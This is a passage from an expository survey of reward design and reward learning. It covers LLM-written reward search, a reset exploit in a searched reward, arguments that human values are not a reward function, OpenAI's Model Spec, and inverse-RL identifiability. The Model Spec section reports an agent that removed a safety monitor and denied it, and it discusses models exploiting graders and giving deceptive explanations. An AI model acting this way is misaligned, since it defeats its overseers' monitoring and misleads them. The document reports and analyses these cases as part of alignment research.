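Since 2023, language models have done much of the searching. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated robot's environment and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and the system trained a policy on each and scored the policy with a fitness function. GPT-4 then received the best program and a summary of how each of its parts changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, repeated in five separate runs, the resulting rewards beat those written by experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. The paper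 cites a survey in which 92 per cent of practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, so the method largely automates what people were already doing.

*Eureka* builds each round on only the best program from the previous round, so a bad round can lose progress. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best programs found so far and prompts the language model in three ways: to try something new, to make a good reward more stable, or to combine two good ones. For six of its 14 tasks, it reports scores on a scale where 0 is the result of training on bare task success and 1 is the result of training on the expert's reward. *R2E* averages 2.49 and *Eureka* 1.46. More than half of the 2.49 comes from one task, opening a cabinet, which the expert's reward handled badly. Without that task, *R2E* still leads, by about 1.36 to 1.13.

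The cabinet results also reproduce Singh and colleagues' finding on a harder problem. Policies trained directly on task success scored 0.00, those trained on the expert's reward 0.12, and those trained on the searched reward 1.00. But the search used this same score to choose the reward. If the score omits something, such as how hard a robot presses on a patient's arm, the search does not select for it.

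The fitness score can measure something other than a robot's success at a task. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the model that proposes the rewards, using the resulting agents' scores on validation problems, including some in mathematics. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) scores candidate reward formulas by how closely the resulting behaviour matches an expert's.

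### Evolving goals with no task in mind

All these methods look for rewards that serve a known purpose. In *Habitats* (November 2026), Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama searched for rewards without one. Their system evolves a population of reward programs, each paired with a policy trained on it. In every generation, it tests every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy scores higher on its own reward than any other policy in the population, and higher than random behaviour. One language model, the Planner, uses the table of scores to pick parents and describe what to try next. A second, the Mutator, writes the new reward code.

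Bolouri and colleagues tested this in a card-playing sandbox and on three simulated bodies, with three runs of each. They compared it with a version that had no Planner and one that wrote each new reward from scratch. They measured diversity by comparing the policies' rows in the table. The distance between two policies ranges from near 0 if they do well on the same rewards to 1 if they do well on entirely different ones. The average distance at the end was 0.38, against 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 for rewards written from scratch. A simulated cheetah learned to gallop backwards, and the card rewards progressed from putting cards in ascending order to games about prime numbers and divisibility. In one run, a policy for an arithmetic game beat several specialists at their own rewards and eliminated them, after which the Planner restored the diversity.

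The evolved skills also helped with tasks the system had not seen. On ten new card tasks, a controller learned to switch between 15 of the evolved policies. After 10,000 episodes it won 62 per cent of comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000. Policies evolved without the Planner won 53 per cent, a difference of only two or three comparisons out of 30. The 10,000 episodes don't include the computation used to evolve the policies, which is worthwhile only if someone reuses them often. The diversity figures also need some caution, because each method's policies were tested on rewards that the same method had invented.

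The survival rule favours rewards that an agent can learn, whether or not anyone would want the result. A reward for galloping backwards survives by the same criterion as a reward for walking, and so would a reward for something harmful. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that the method could produce unintended goals outside a simulation. They recommend human approval before anyone uses the results, so a person would have to judge each goal after the search found it.

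### A searched reward meets an exploit

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, asked whether a searched reward still works in situations that the search did not include. Each candidate had four needs, which an agent in a grid world could satisfy by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door or box. The inner reward was the fall in a weighted drive:

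V = Σ w · h², and reward = V before the step − V after it

Here h is the level of each need, between 0 and 1, and w is its weight. The search also set how much each event relieved its need and how quickly the need grew back, for a total of 12 numbers. The agent learned from this reward and the ordinary task reward together. Metoyer tried 120 candidates with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples new candidates around the best ones so far, and another 120 chosen at random. Metoyer used each candidate to train agents on two tasks involving keys and doors. The search alone took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each.

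Metoyer then tested the winner of each search on the two training tasks and on a third task that neither search had used. The figures are the average success rate over the whole of training, for 20 new agents per entry:

| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
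| Winner of random search | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Winner of CMA-ES | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Designed by hand | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The searched rewards transferred well, considering that agents without them learned almost nothing on the new task. The hand-designed reward did better there, but Metoyer had built into it the knowledge that picking up the key and opening the locked door mattered. On UnlockPickup, where it had no such knowledge built in, it did much worse than the searched rewards. On the training tasks, the statistical tests found no advantage for the evolutionary search over random guessing. Metoyer suggests that most of a reward's success may come from getting four yes-or-no choices right, and about one random candidate in 16 would get all four right.

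For the last test, Metoyer gave new agents on DoorKey a free action that reset all four needs to zero. The average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 for agents with no inner reward at all, and the number of agents that solved the task reliably fell from all 20 to 4. Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the formula before running the test. Each need starts at 0.5, so with the winning weights the starting drive is 0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406), or about 0.64. This is the most reward the needs can give in one episode, and an agent can collect all of it by pressing reset on the first step.

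Agents without the reset action already collected 0.59 on average, so the exploit added very little. It did harm by using up the needs for picking up, dropping and opening, which never grow back in the winning reward. After one reset, keys and doors therefore give no reward for the rest of the episode. The inner reward had helped only because the agent had to do useful things to earn it. Metoyer advises putting foreseeable exploits into the environments used for the search. That should help with resets, but the designer still has to think of the exploit first, just as when writing a reward by hand.

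### What the designer still has to choose

In the optimal reward framework, the designer no longer writes r but still writes F and P. This is easier in some ways, because a fitness function can judge an agent's whole lifetime after it ends and doesn't have to guide learning along the way. *Eureka* can also work from a person's written comments on what the robot did. But to find a good reward, the search has to run many agents through whole lifetimes under bad ones, which nobody would allow in a real house. The designer therefore needs a simulation, and whatever the simulation leaves out has no influence on the reward. Choosing F also requires deciding which measurements stand for what people want, a question that Silver and Sutton leave open about grounded rewards.

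Even with the right fitness function, selection can produce agents that don't value fitness. The agent in the first experiment dislikes thirst because thirst kept its predecessors from eating. If it moved to a world where thirsty agents could eat, it would still walk to the water and eat less as a result. Similarly, Singh and colleagues note that well-fed animals will work eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain, which does nothing for their survival. Like Metoyer's reset action, the electrode was absent from the environments where selection took place.

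The inner reward itself differs from fitness, and the framework selects it because of that difference. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. A learner could also misgeneralise the inner reward, which would put its goals two steps away from the designer's.

The reader of Byrnes's post hoped that learning outside the agent's lifetime would produce agents that care about real outcomes, as evolution did with people. The worm experiment supports a modest version of this, since the outer search found a reward that made the bird behave better than it could have by learning from fitness alone. It doesn't show that such a search tends towards kindness. Evolution also produced *Portia*, a spider that Belikov describes luring other spiders in their own webs by imitating the vibrations of a trapped insect. If a search produced concern for others,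 it would be because the chosen fitness function and environments favoured it, and the designer would need a way to tell real concern from behaviour that only looked like it during the search.

Hamidi and Deacon think that even evolution doesn't fully explain where reward comes from. Reward depends on set points, and set points depend on evolution, but evolution can't explain the origin of the self-maintaining, self-copying things it needs to get started. They look to the physics of how life began, where linked chemical processes might keep each other going. In their view, an agent whose reward comes from an engineer has no goals of its own, because "its normativity is borrowed, not generated", and a search over rewards would not change that as long as the engineer chose the fitness function. This is an objection to calling such a machine an agent in the full sense. Borrowed goals suit someone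 who wants a machine to pursue other people's goals, and a process that generated its own would be harder to steer.

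## The case that human values are not a reward function

Every approach described so far produces a rule that assigns numbers to states and actions. Some critics think no such rule can represent what people value, in which case better ways of learning one won't help much. In *The Specification Trap*, revised in April 2026, Austin Spizzirri makes the broadest version of this case, against anything a designer fixes in advance and then optimises, including written principles. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue more narrowly in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that reward learning is unsuitable outside limited tasks.

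### From what people choose to what they ought to choose

David Hume observed in 1739 that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Methods that learn values from people start with facts, such as which route a driver took or which of two answers a rater picked. Spizzirri points out that the rater may have acted from conviction, on a whim, to fit in, or to influence what the machine does later, and the record would be the same in each case.

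Knowing people's motives also would not settle what they ought to do. Suppose Pittsburgh's taxi drivers regularly cut through a narrow street past a school. A perfect model of their rewards would include a preference for that street, and a navigation system built on it would send everyone else there too. The model would describe the drivers accurately without establishing whether anyone ought to drive past the school.

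Assistance games supply the missing premise by assuming that the human has a reward function and that the machine ought to maximise it. Spizzirri replies that this doesn't close the gap, because somebody still had to decide that values take that form and that a machine should serve them. That is true but less damaging than it sounds, because designers can state such a premise openly and defend it, much as a hospital defends acting on its patients' informed choices without having answered Hume. Spizzirri's own alternative also needs such a premise, and Spizzirri accepts that nothing solves the problem in the philosophical sense. So a learned reward has no moral authority of its own, but it doesn't follow that values have some other form.

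Another reply is that behaviour and feelings are evidence about what is valuable, as a thermometer reading is evidence about temperature. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) develops a similar idea for natural minds. On this view, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, not what the mind is trying to maximise. For example, someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, even though no new reward signal has arrived.

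Formally, this is close to an assistance game, with a hidden parameter θ and reward signals as observations. Under standard assumptions, ordinary reinforcement learning still finds the right values if the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, as when the target is healthy eating and the signal is sugar. The learner can't tell from the signal alone which situation it is in. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether anything in the world makes such values accurate. Spizzirri similarly argues that even if moral realism is true and there are objective moral facts, there is no agreed way to check that a machine has learned them rather than the biases of the people it observed.

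### Values without a common measure

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

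A small change to the example shows how a gap in someone's preferences differs from a tie. Suppose the move now comes with an extra 100 dollars a year. If the options had been exactly equal, the money would decide the choice, but someone torn between freedom and security would probably be just as torn. No reward function can reproduce this, because it gives each option a number. If neither number is larger, the options are equal, and any bonus that counts at all breaks the tie. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

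Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people often construct a preference in the course of choosing, whereas an economist in Samuelson's tradition might say that the person eventually stays or goes and so reveals a preference they already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps: judge the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other where possible, and then decide. A single number for the outcome discards the person's reasons, which would let an observer predict how they would judge something new. This criticism applies even to someone whose preferences have no gaps.

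Spizzirri argues that a learned rule for settling conflicts between values is itself a value judgement, and that people disagree about such rules as they do about the values themselves.

### Preferences that no Markov reward can express

Even someone with complete preferences may be unable to turn them into a standard reward function. Standard reward functions are Markovian, meaning they depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks have no such reward function.

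A version of one of their examples needs only two states. A robot goes back and forth between two dining rooms and lays the table in each, with the forks on the left or on the right. The owner will accept either side as long as both rooms match. Let the rewards for left and right be a and b in the first room, and c and d in the second:

| Policy | Reward per round trip | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
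| Left in both rooms | a + c | Yes |
| Right in both rooms | b + d | Yes |
| Left, then right | a + d | No |
| Right, then left | b + c | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four numbers can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor.

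Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that takes a task and a small environment and either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

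The fork problem is easy to fix. If the state also records which side the robot used last, the owner can reward a match. Similarly, rewarding a kept promise requires a state that records the promise. Reward machines, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, attach a small memory of this kind to the reward. Much of the limit therefore comes from what the designer put into the state. But the designer has to know which parts of the past matter, because recording all of it would make learning impractical.

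More memory does not obviously help with the cases in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove there that a goal built from several rewards can be expressed as a single reward in the same environment only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose the user of the fitness agent wants long-run sleep to reach some minimum and, once it does, as many steps as possible. In a weighted sum, an extra hour of sleep is worth the same number of steps above the minimum as below it, so no choice of weights reproduces the user's ranking of policies.

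Risk aversion is similarly hard to capture with a reward function. Many people would take a guaranteed total of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, but an agent that maximises expected reward takes the gamble, because its expected total is 5.5. A third class of tasks concerns what the agent could have done. For example, "always be able to return to the start" requires that the agent always have a way back, even if it never takes it.

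Skalse and Abate also note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. A designer could give a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for anything else. But the designer would need to know the right action in every state, which leaves little to learn. They set aside this sense of "express", in which a reward only has to make the right policy optimal, because training in complicated environments rarely finds the best policy. A reward therefore also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

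### Several rewards, or uncertainty about one

If a single number can't represent human values, a machine can use a vector of rewards, with a separate score for each value. One option then ranks above another only if it scores at least as well on every value and better on at least one. This gives a partial ordering, in which emigrating and staying can remain unranked, with or without the extra 100 dollars. Using intervals instead of exact scores can have the same effect.

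Uncertainty over rewards, as in an assistance game, does not reproduce a preferential gap. Suppose the machine thinks it equally likely that freedom or security matters more to this person, and the two options come out equal on average. The extra 100 dollars then makes emigrating better on average, just as it would with a single known reward. Asking the person first works if they know which matters more to them, but someone with a preferential gap has no answer to give.

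Critics object that under any such scheme the machine still has to act. Spizzirri's example is content moderation, which has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. A moderator must either remove a post or leave it up. If neither option is better, the system can apply a hidden weighting, which brings back the common scale; choose arbitrarily, which gives up the claim to follow human values; or ask a human, which is impossible for millions of posts.

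This is a fair objection to the view that a vector of rewards settles hard cases, but it applies equally to every other decision-maker, including people. Spizzirri says the proposed alternative would also have to choose, and calls it a way of living with pluralism, "which is all that humans manage". An arbitrary choice is also less of a failure than it sounds if neither option is better. A partial ordering helps in practice because it lets the machine tell when it has reached such a choice. In the emigration case, the machine should then lay out both options and leave the decision to the person, whereas a machine with a single reward would have recommended one.

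### Situations the system itself creates

Spizzirri's third argument builds on the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a program can tell what an action changes and which changes matter. Designers fix a system's values for the world as it is, but a widely used system changes that world. Suppose they train it to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that do not match its internal processing. Or suppose they train it to get users' consent before doing anything important, and users come to approve almost anything because the system has cultivated their trust. In Spizzirri's view, "transparency" and "consent" have each split into two concepts, so new ratings based on the old concepts would not help.

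The examples don't quite support that conclusion. People knew long before AI that a fluent explanation can be false and that a flatterer can win consent. The designers seem to have left out part of what transparency already meant. Raters who could detect the false explanations would presumably mark them down. But the warning still holds, because nobody can list all such omissions beforehand, and a system that optimises the old definition can score higher by exploiting them.

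The natural response is to keep updating the specification. Spizzirri supports updating it but calls the result "a fresher dead snapshot", since the system optimises a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri would prefer an open specification, in which the system's concepts of value keep developing as it interacts with people. No one has yet shown that this can work. Spizzirri acknowledges that the system's values might diverge from human ones and that someone might manipulate the process. An open specification would also remove a fixed standard that people could check the system against. It seems poorly suited to correcting an assistant that manipulates consent, because it would let the assistant revise what it means by consent.

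Spizzirri argues more broadly that the remedies for the three problems undermine each other. Richer behavioural data is meant to narrow Hume's gap, but it also captures people's conflicting values. Keeping objectives separate preserves those conflicts, but the data can't determine how to trade the objectives off, and their meaning may change once the system is in use. This argument describes the known remedies well, though Spizzirri doesn't claim to prove that no other remedy exists.

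### Where a reward is good enough

Defenders of reward learning can answer that a reward needs to be adequate only for its task, and both sets of critics largely agree. Spizzirri says that fixed specifications are often adequate for bounded tools that people monitor, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning in narrow settings where people are willing to put their values on one scale. Choosing a route is such a setting, because drivers routinely trade minutes against left turns, and the tradeoff doesn't involve values such as justice.

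The dispute is therefore mostly about general-purpose assistants and systems that act on their own for long periods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected, instead of the user's preferences. These standards are easier to describe in words than in numbers.

### Values in prose: OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI made the change because, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

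The document ranks sources of instruction more firmly than it ranks values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within what developers allow. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

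One passage in OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the difference between what people choose and what they would choose on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage's example of a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user think again, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's second thoughts as a decision the user has already made. A reward learned from the user's past emails would contain no such rule unless somebody added it. A written spec also lets outsiders see what a company has decided and object to it. Mowshowitz, for example, complains that OpenAI cut back guidance to love humanity and be curious as if it were a matter of style.

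Much still depends on interpretation. Mowshowitz observes that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about hard cases. Spizzirri makes the same complaint about written constitutions for AI, where "be helpful" and "be harmless" conflict and nothing specifies how to resolve the conflict. The model has to learn how to weigh them against each other, and the weighting it learns is harder to inspect than one in a written formula.

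Even checking whether a model has followed the Spec takes interpretation. In one set of tests that OpenAI describes on its alignment blog, a second model grades the answers. Its grades were more accurate when it had a short rubric for each prompt as well as the Spec, though in theory the Spec should be enough. One rubric, for example, noted that only a single haiku would comply. At least one researcher reviewed every prompt by hand.

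The model then has to learn to behave as the document describes. If a company trains the model on a grader's scores, the grader is in effect a reward function that the model can learn to exploit. OpenAI has not yet published results from the new training methods it is exploring, and it says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

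## Does complete knowledge of behaviour determine the reward?

Even if the critics are wrong and what a person wants does amount to a reward function, complete knowledge of the person's behaviour does not determine it. Suppose an observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action in each state, where each action leads, and how the person's choices depend on the reward, including the discount factor and the temperature. Infinitely many reward functions still fit the behaviour perfectly, and they can differ on something as basic as whether a day at home is more rewarding than a day at work. The reward is therefore only partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data leave more than one candidate.

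In principle, an observer can learn the policy and the transition dynamics by counting actions and transitions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a soft-optimal agent eventually takes every action. If it can also get from any state to any other, a long enough record includes every action in every state, but the record doesn't show when the agent receives its reward.

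### A wage and a signing bonus

In a simple example, an agent is either at Home or at Work, and each day it can stay or move. Staying at Work gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at Work forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and moving there from Home and then staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best policy is to go to Work and stay there.

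Now suppose the employer replaces the daily wage with a signing bonus. The agent gets 9 for going to Work and nothing for staying there, and it has to pay 10 if it leaves. The value of each action, assuming the agent does as well as possible afterwards, is then:

| Action | Reward (wage) | Value (wage) | Reward (bonus) | Value (bonus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | 0 | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Go to Work | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
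| Stay at Work | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave Work | 0 | 8.1 | −10 | −1.9 |

Under both schemes, going to Work beats staying at Home by 0.9 and staying at Work beats leaving by 1.9, so the best policy is the same.

The bonus scheme is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

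new reward = old reward + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential is 0 at Home and 10 at Work. The reward for going to Work therefore rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, the reward for staying at Work becomes 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, and the reward for leaving becomes 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

To see why shaping never changes the best policy, add up the extra terms along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step:

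[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. In the table, values at Home change by 0 and values at Work by −10.

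The penalty for leaving is essential. Without it, an agent that received 9 for going to Work and kept its wage would do best to go back and forth, collecting 9 every other day for a total of about 47. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that unless the designer knows more about the environment, shaping and multiplying all the rewards by a positive number are the only changes sure to preserve the best policy.

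This result is an obstacle for an observer, because an agent on a wage and an agent on a bonus behave identically.

Watching the agent learn the job might not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping has the same effect on a Q-learning agent as different starting estimates. Suppose an agent on the bonus scheme starts with all its estimates at 0, and an agent on the wage starts with estimates of 0 for both actions at Home and 10 for both at Work. Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amounts. If they choose actions by comparing the estimates within each state, an observer who doesn't know the starting estimates can't use their behaviour at any stage of learning to tell which agent is which.

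### Every reward that fits

For a soft-optimal agent, Cao and colleagues give the complete set of rewards that fit. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The choice formula from the first section is the same as π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ), where σ is the temperature and V(s) is σ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q/σ) over all actions. Taking logarithms gives σ · log π = Q − V. Since Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives:

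r(s, a) = σ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Here v is the agent's value function, which the observer doesn't know. Cao and colleagues proved that for any choice of v, the resulting reward makes the observed policy soft-optimal and has v as its value function.

We can check this by adding the discounted value of the next state to r, which gives Q(s, a) = σ · log π(a | s) + v(s), so exp(Q/σ) equals π(a | s) · exp(v(s)/σ). The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so summing exp(Q/σ) over the actions gives exp(v(s)/σ). Multiplying the logarithm of this sum by σ gives v(s), as the soft Bellman equation requires. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value function, and the choice formula then returns the observed policy.

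Any two rewards in this set differ only by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002, nearly two decades before the machine learning version.

At a temperature of 1, the agent on the wage goes to Work on 67 per cent of the days it starts at Home, and stays at Work on 84 per cent of the days it starts there. Four choices of v give four rewards that predict exactly these percentages:

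| | v = 0 in both states | v = 10.9 at Home, 11.7 at Work (the wage) | v = 10.9 at Home, 1.7 at Work (the bonus) | v = 20.9 at Home, 1.7 at Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at Home | −1.09 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Work | −0.41 | 0 | 9 | 19 |
| Stay at Work | −0.17 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave Work | −1.86 | 0 | −10 | −19 |

In the last column, staying at Home gives a reward of 1 and staying at Work gives 0, the reverse of the wage. The agent still goes to Work because the trip gives a reward of 19, and it stays because leaving carries a penalty of 19. Someone who saw only the rewards for staying would conclude that the agent likes being at Home and puts up with Work. Behaviour shows how the actions available in a state compare once their consequences are included, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows.

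The rewards in the first column are the logarithms of the choice probabilities. This solution exists for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. The exponentials of these rewards add up to 1 in each state, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state has a value of zero. The future is therefore worth the same whatever the agent does, and the agent can choose by immediate reward alone. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a reward myopic.

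If the reward can be any function of state and action, the myopic reward makes every such policy soft-optimal, so none can count as evidence against soft-optimal choice, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out. Even someone who regularly did the opposite of what they wanted would be soft-optimal for some reward, though not their own. An IRL method that returned the myopic reward would fit the data perfectly, but it would only have copied the policy and taken logarithms.

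Counting equations shows how much is missing. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, because the last one follows from the others. That leaves n × k − n × (k − 1) = n numbers undetermined, one for each state, and these are the values v(s). In the example there are four rewards, two probabilities and two free numbers. On the Pittsburgh road map, a reward with a separate number for every move would have about 300,000 free numbers, one for each road segment, however long the taxis drove. (Ziebart and colleagues largely avoided this by using a short list of features, which is an assumption about what drivers care about.)

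### What each kind of data leaves open

People can also compare two pieces of behaviour, and their comparisons may distinguish between rewards that demonstrations can't. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what would remain unknown about the reward even with unlimited data of each kind. They treat a data source as a function from a reward to the data it would produce. If two rewards produce the same data, no amount of data from that source will reveal which is correct.

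Rewards can also depend on where an action happens to lead, which adds another ambiguity. Suppose the bus to Work breaks down half the time and leaves the agent at Home. A reward of 4 for arriving and 0 for a breakdown has the same average as a reward of 2 in either case. The agent chooses before it knows which will happen, so only the average affects its behaviour.

The table lists the main results. Each row leaves open everything that the rows above it leave open, and something more. In noisy comparisons, the person usually picks the better option, with soft-optimal probabilities at a known temperature.

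| Unlimited data of this kind | What becomes unknown |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and any shaping whose potential is the same in every starting state |
| Demonstrations by a soft-optimal agent | All other potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
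| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | How much worse the rejected actions are, and most of what concerns states the agent never visits |

An optimal agent reveals little about its reward because it never makes a mistake. An observer can construct every reward that fits its policy by choosing a value for each state and a shortfall for each rejected action, meaning how much worse it is than the chosen one. The shortfall can be any positive number. In the Home and Work example, the observer chooses two values and two shortfalls, so four free numbers determine the four rewards. Leaving Work could be worse than staying by 1.9 or by 1,900. A soft-optimal agent sometimes takes the worse action, and how often it does so reveals the shortfall. It leaves Work on 16 per cent of days, so at a temperature of 1, leaving must be worse by log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. The reward also can't be zero everywhere,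 because the agent would then choose each action equally often.

If the optimal agent starts at Work, the observer never sees it at Home. Staying at Home might then give a reward of 100 a day, as long as leaving Work carries a penalty of at least 890. Rewards in places the agent never visits are still partly constrained, because the penalty for getting there must be large enough to keep an optimal agent away.

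Clips do better because they can isolate a single step. Suppose a rater chooses between a clip of one day staying at Work and a clip of one day staying at Home, at a temperature of 1. If the true reward is the wage, the rater picks Work 73 per cent of the time. With the bonus, the figure is 50 per cent, and with the reward in the last column of the earlier table, it is 27 per cent. Repeating this one question often enough therefore distinguishes three rewards that cannot be told apart by observing behaviour, however long the observation lasts.

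Comparisons of whole episodes lose this advantage if every episode starts at Home, because shaping then changes every total by the same amount and the change cancels. If some episodes start at Work, comparing them with episodes that start at Home reveals any difference in potential between the two places.

The result for clips depends on asking raters some strange questions, such as whether one day at Home is better than an empty clip. If raters only compare clips of equal length, nobody can detect a constant added to every reward. The result also assumes that raters judge a clip by the rewards in it. If a rater saw the agent arrive at Work and gave it credit for future wages, the rater would be judging by value, and the comparison would no longer separate the wage from the bonus.

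Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. Suppose an agent's only choice is between a guaranteed reward of 5 and an even chance of a prize or nothing. It should gamble if the prize is worth 11 but not if it is worth 6. In both cases, perfect comparisons of the outcomes show only that the prize beats 5 and 5 beats nothing. A noisy rater at a temperature of 1 prefers the prize to 5 about 73 per cent of the time if it is worth 6 and 99.8 per cent of the time if it is worth 11, so the error rate indicates how much the prize is worth. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Asking people to choose between gambles, as economists do, also reveals the relative sizes of rewards, though not their overall scale.

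This comparison orders sources by how informative they are. One source is at least as informative as another if it distinguishes every pair of rewards that the other distinguishes. It follows that processing data cannot remove an ambiguity. For example, if two rewards give the same Q values, they also give the same policy, the same demonstrations and the same result for anything else calculated from those values.

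Some sources of information about the reward can't be ranked, because each reveals something the other doesn't. The agent's Q values, if an observer could read them, would determine the shaping potential, because subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q leaves the average immediate reward. But they would not show how that reward is divided between arriving and breaking down. Exact scores for whole episodes would show this division but leave some of the shaping unknown.

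### Why more data doesn't help

A finite record adds a separate problem, estimation error, which shrinks as the record grows. After 100 days that start at Home, the observer's estimate of how often the agent goes to Work is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and after 10,000 such days by about half a point. But the wage and the bonus give every possible record the same probability, so a longer record doesn't help the observer tell them apart.

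Recent work has greatly improved how quickly more data reduces the error that data can reduce. In earlier guarantees for how well a learned reward explains an expert's behaviour, the error shrank with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so cutting it to a tenth took 100 times as many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that ten times as many are enough for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights shrinks equally fast. They also proved that no method can estimate the weights substantially faster when each action's outcome is certain and the expert is soft-optimal for some reward of this form.

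Their measure of error ignores changes in the reward that leave behaviour the same. The method looks for the weights that best explain the demonstrations, but some changes to the weights make no difference to how well they do so. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these are exactly the changes that amount to potential shaping or to altering rewards for steps that never occur. More demonstrations help to estimate the rest of the reward, but they can't distinguish between weights that differ only in these ways. The theorem about faster learning either assumes that the chosen features rule out such changes or applies only to the part of the reward that affects behaviour.

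*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the same restriction in its definitions. It calls the remaining directions the identifiable subspace. Demonstrations under given dynamics provide information only about the part of the reward in this subspace. Carefully choosing which demonstrations to collect narrows the estimate within the subspace, but learning about the reward outside it requires a change in the dynamics.

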